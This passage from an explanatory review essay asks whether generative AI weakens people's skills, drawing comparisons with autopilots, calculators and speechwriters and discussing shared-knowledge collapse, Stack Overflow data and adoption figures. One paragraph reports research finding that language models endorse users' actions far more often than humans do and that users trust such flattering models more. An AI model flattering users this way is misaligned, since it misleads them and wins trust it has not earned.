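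Supervising AI agents has no good match in the table, but it resembles flying a plane with an autopilot. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites research on pilots by Casner and colleagues (2014), which found that automation left their manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. It also made their minds wander more. By analogy, a programmer who supervises agents might still write a line of code well but find it harder to work out why a large program has failed. Unlike most office workers, pilots have to pass regular tests.

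For writing and reasoning, the closest precedent for generative AI may be delegating the work to other people. Politicians have speechwriters, and some pupils have always persuaded an older brother or sister to do their homework. A minister who has used speechwriters for twenty years may well have become a worse writer. But speechwriters are expensive and siblings aren't always willing to help, so few people could delegate most of their writing.

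### Does AI differ in kind?

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that earlier tools stored information and did calculations but left people to compose their own thoughts, while generative AI takes over composing too. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) similarly describe AI agents as the first technology to offer a substitute for inference.

If they are right, people may no longer be able to move on to harder work, as they did with earlier tools. A pupil with a calculator still had to decide which calculation a problem needed, but a chatbot can make that decision, explain it and write up the answer. People may also find it harder to check the result. The accountant can spot a mistyped sum because she knows without the calculator roughly how large the answer should be, but someone who has always left the reasoning to a chatbot may have no independent way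 to judge the answer.

Chatbots also adapt to their users, which could make them more persuasive than older tools. Riva and colleagues cite research in which language models endorsed people's actions about 50% more often than humans did, and participants trusted the flattering models more. But in another experiment with 1,500 participants, a flattering model brought people with opposite views closer together and made them more accurate on questions with objective answers.

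The line between calculation and inference is less clear than these arguments suggest. A navigation app already compares several routes and infers which will be fastest, work that drivers used to do themselves. Chatbots differ more clearly in the range of tasks they can take on. Someone who relies on a navigation app still practices planning when they prepare a budget or a lesson, but they could use a chatbot to plan all three.

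AI's new abilities can help people as well as harm them. A program that can write an essay can also explain what is wrong with a student's own draft, which no calculator could do. If AI differs in kind from earlier technologies, evidence about those technologies is a weaker guide to both its benefits and its harms. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* itself treats the argument for harm as a hypothesis with early and limited support.

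### Could shared knowledge shrink?

If people put less effort into solving problems because they use AI, this might also affect people who never use it. Suppose a programmer solves an unusual problem and posts the solution online, where thousands of others learn from it. If a chatbot solves the problem in a private conversation instead, only the programmer gets the answer. Kallel and El Louadi discuss a 2026 model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and two colleagues in which this process can reinforce itself. In the model, as people contribute less, shared knowledge shrinks, and AI systems that draw on it eventually give worse advice too.

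In the model, the outcome depends heavily on how far people cut their effort as AI improves:

*elasticity of effort* = *percentage fall in effort* / *percentage rise in AI accuracy*

If accuracy rises by 10%, effort falls by about 2% with an elasticity of 0.2 and by about 30% with an elasticity of 3. Knowledge collapses only if people cut their effort sharply. The model does not estimate the elasticity, and Kallel and El Louadi expect it to differ between occupations. Doctors and engineers may keep working hard at problems that AI can solve because they have licences and reputations to protect, but people whose effort nobody checks may not.

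The most relevant evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Questions there fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. Programmers may have stopped thinking through some problems, or they may have moved the same thinking to private chats and company websites. Kallel and El Louadi say the main difficulty is telling these apart. They also criticise the model for assuming that AI adds nothing to shared knowledge, since AlphaFold, an AI system, has given biologists a large collection of predicted protein structures.

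### From disrupted attention to lost reasoning?

The review by Žnidarič and colleagues gives some support to the idea that AI differs in kind from older digital technologies. Its latest version covers 563 empirical papers on those older technologies and 21 on AI. The older research mostly describes disruptions to how people allocate mental resources, such as fragmented attention and overloaded working memory. From the AI papers, Žnidarič and colleagues hypothesize, more tentatively, that AI erodes people's ability to plan, reason and judge for themselves. They describe this as a move from "a crisis of attention to a crisis of agency".

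Researchers' choices could have produced much of this contrast. Many of the older papers studied attention, often in children and adolescents, while the AI papers concentrated on abilities such as critical thinking and creativity, almost always in adults and university students. If hardly anyone has tested whether chatbots disrupt children's attention, the lack of such findings is weak evidence that they don't. Žnidarič and colleagues acknowledge that the differences largely reflect how new AI research is. The AI studies also relied heavily on self-reports.

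The review looked only for harms and did not assess the quality of individual studies. If 30 out of 100 studies of a tool found harm, 50 found no effect and 20 found a benefit, a search for harms would tend to pick out the 30. A badly designed study among them would count as much as a good one. The review is therefore useful for identifying possible harms, but not for estimating how common or large they are.

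Žnidarič and colleagues also mapped which papers cite each other and found the AI literature almost entirely disconnected from the main group. This is consistent with Orben's account of researchers starting again with each new technology. AI researchers who don't know the earlier work could make avoidable mistakes. Those who know the calculator research will probably think to test students without the tool, and those who know the phone research will be wary of asking people to rate their own attention.

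### The case for continuity

People use the same memory and attention with a chatbot as they did with a search engine. Long before ChatGPT, psychologists had found that conditions that improve performance during practice can make people remember less later, and that conditions that worsen it can make them remember more. Riva and colleagues use this distinction between performance and learning to interpret the AI experiments. It implies that pupils could get better practice grades with a chatbot but worse exam results without one. This prediction doesn't depend on chatbots resembling any particular device, so general findings about learning are a better basis for prediction than the history of one tool.

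Institutions can also respond to AI as they responded to calculators. A school might let pupils use a chatbot for research but make them write in class or defend their essays aloud. Kallel and El Louadi think such adaptation has falsified a long series of predicted declines, although researchers never tested most of those predictions. Adaptation is not automatic, since nobody made drivers practise navigating the way schools made pupils practise written arithmetic.

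AI's effects are most likely to resemble those of past technologies where it does something familiar, such as interrupting people or storing facts for them. They are least likely to do so for children who could go through school without ever having to build an argument alone. No technology in the table offers good evidence about people who never learn to write or reason without help.

### Studying AI as it changes and spreads

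*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a survey in which 39.4% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. This was nearly double the share who used personal computers three years after they went on sale. The difference is not surprising, because computers were expensive and most people could open ChatGPT on a device they already owned.

By February 2026, about half of American adults used chatbots, and about a quarter did so every day. The Pew Research Center put daily use at 31% among people aged 18 to 29, 34% among those 30 to 49, and 7% among those 65 and over (*1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily*). Google's Gemini had 950 million monthly users by July (PYMNTS, *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*). OpenAI's Adam Fry said that ChatGPT receives about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google (Schwartz, 2026,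 *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*), but OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*).

Such rapid adoption makes it hard to find a comparison group. Television reached American cities at different times, but ChatGPT became available to most of the country on the same day. Many Americans still don't use chatbots, but these non-users include roughly three quarters of people aged 65 and over, so they differ from users in many ways besides AI use.

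AI is now also part of older tools. Six in ten adults in the survey by Gottfried and colleagues said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results. An experiment that compares a chatbot with an ordinary search engine may therefore compare two kinds of AI, unless the researchers turn the summaries off.

Most people who take up chatbots already have smartphones, which creates two further problems. If teenagers' concentration gets worse over the next five years, it will be difficult to tell how much of the change is due to AI and how much to social media feeds. The effect of AI also depends on what it replaces, as the American and Norwegian television studies suggest. An hour spent asking a chatbot about history could be worse than an hour with a good book but better than an hour of short videos.

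AI also changes while researchers are studying it. Basic calculators did much the same arithmetic from one year to the next, so studies of them stayed relevant. A study that follows pupils with a chatbot for five years might begin with a program that answers questions and end with one that completes whole projects. Short studies avoid this problem but may measure the tool's effects while it is still new to people. Žnidarič and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which ChatGPT improved learning overall, but the benefit tended to decline when students used it for more than about eight weeks. Students may have become more reliant on it or less interested in it.

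Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams, firms or regions that adopt AI assistants at different times, much as the television studies compared cities. Researchers can also study features that are likely to outlast any one product. The Turkish mathematics experiment used GPT-4, which is already old, but schools still have to choose between chatbots that give pupils answers and chatbots that give hints.
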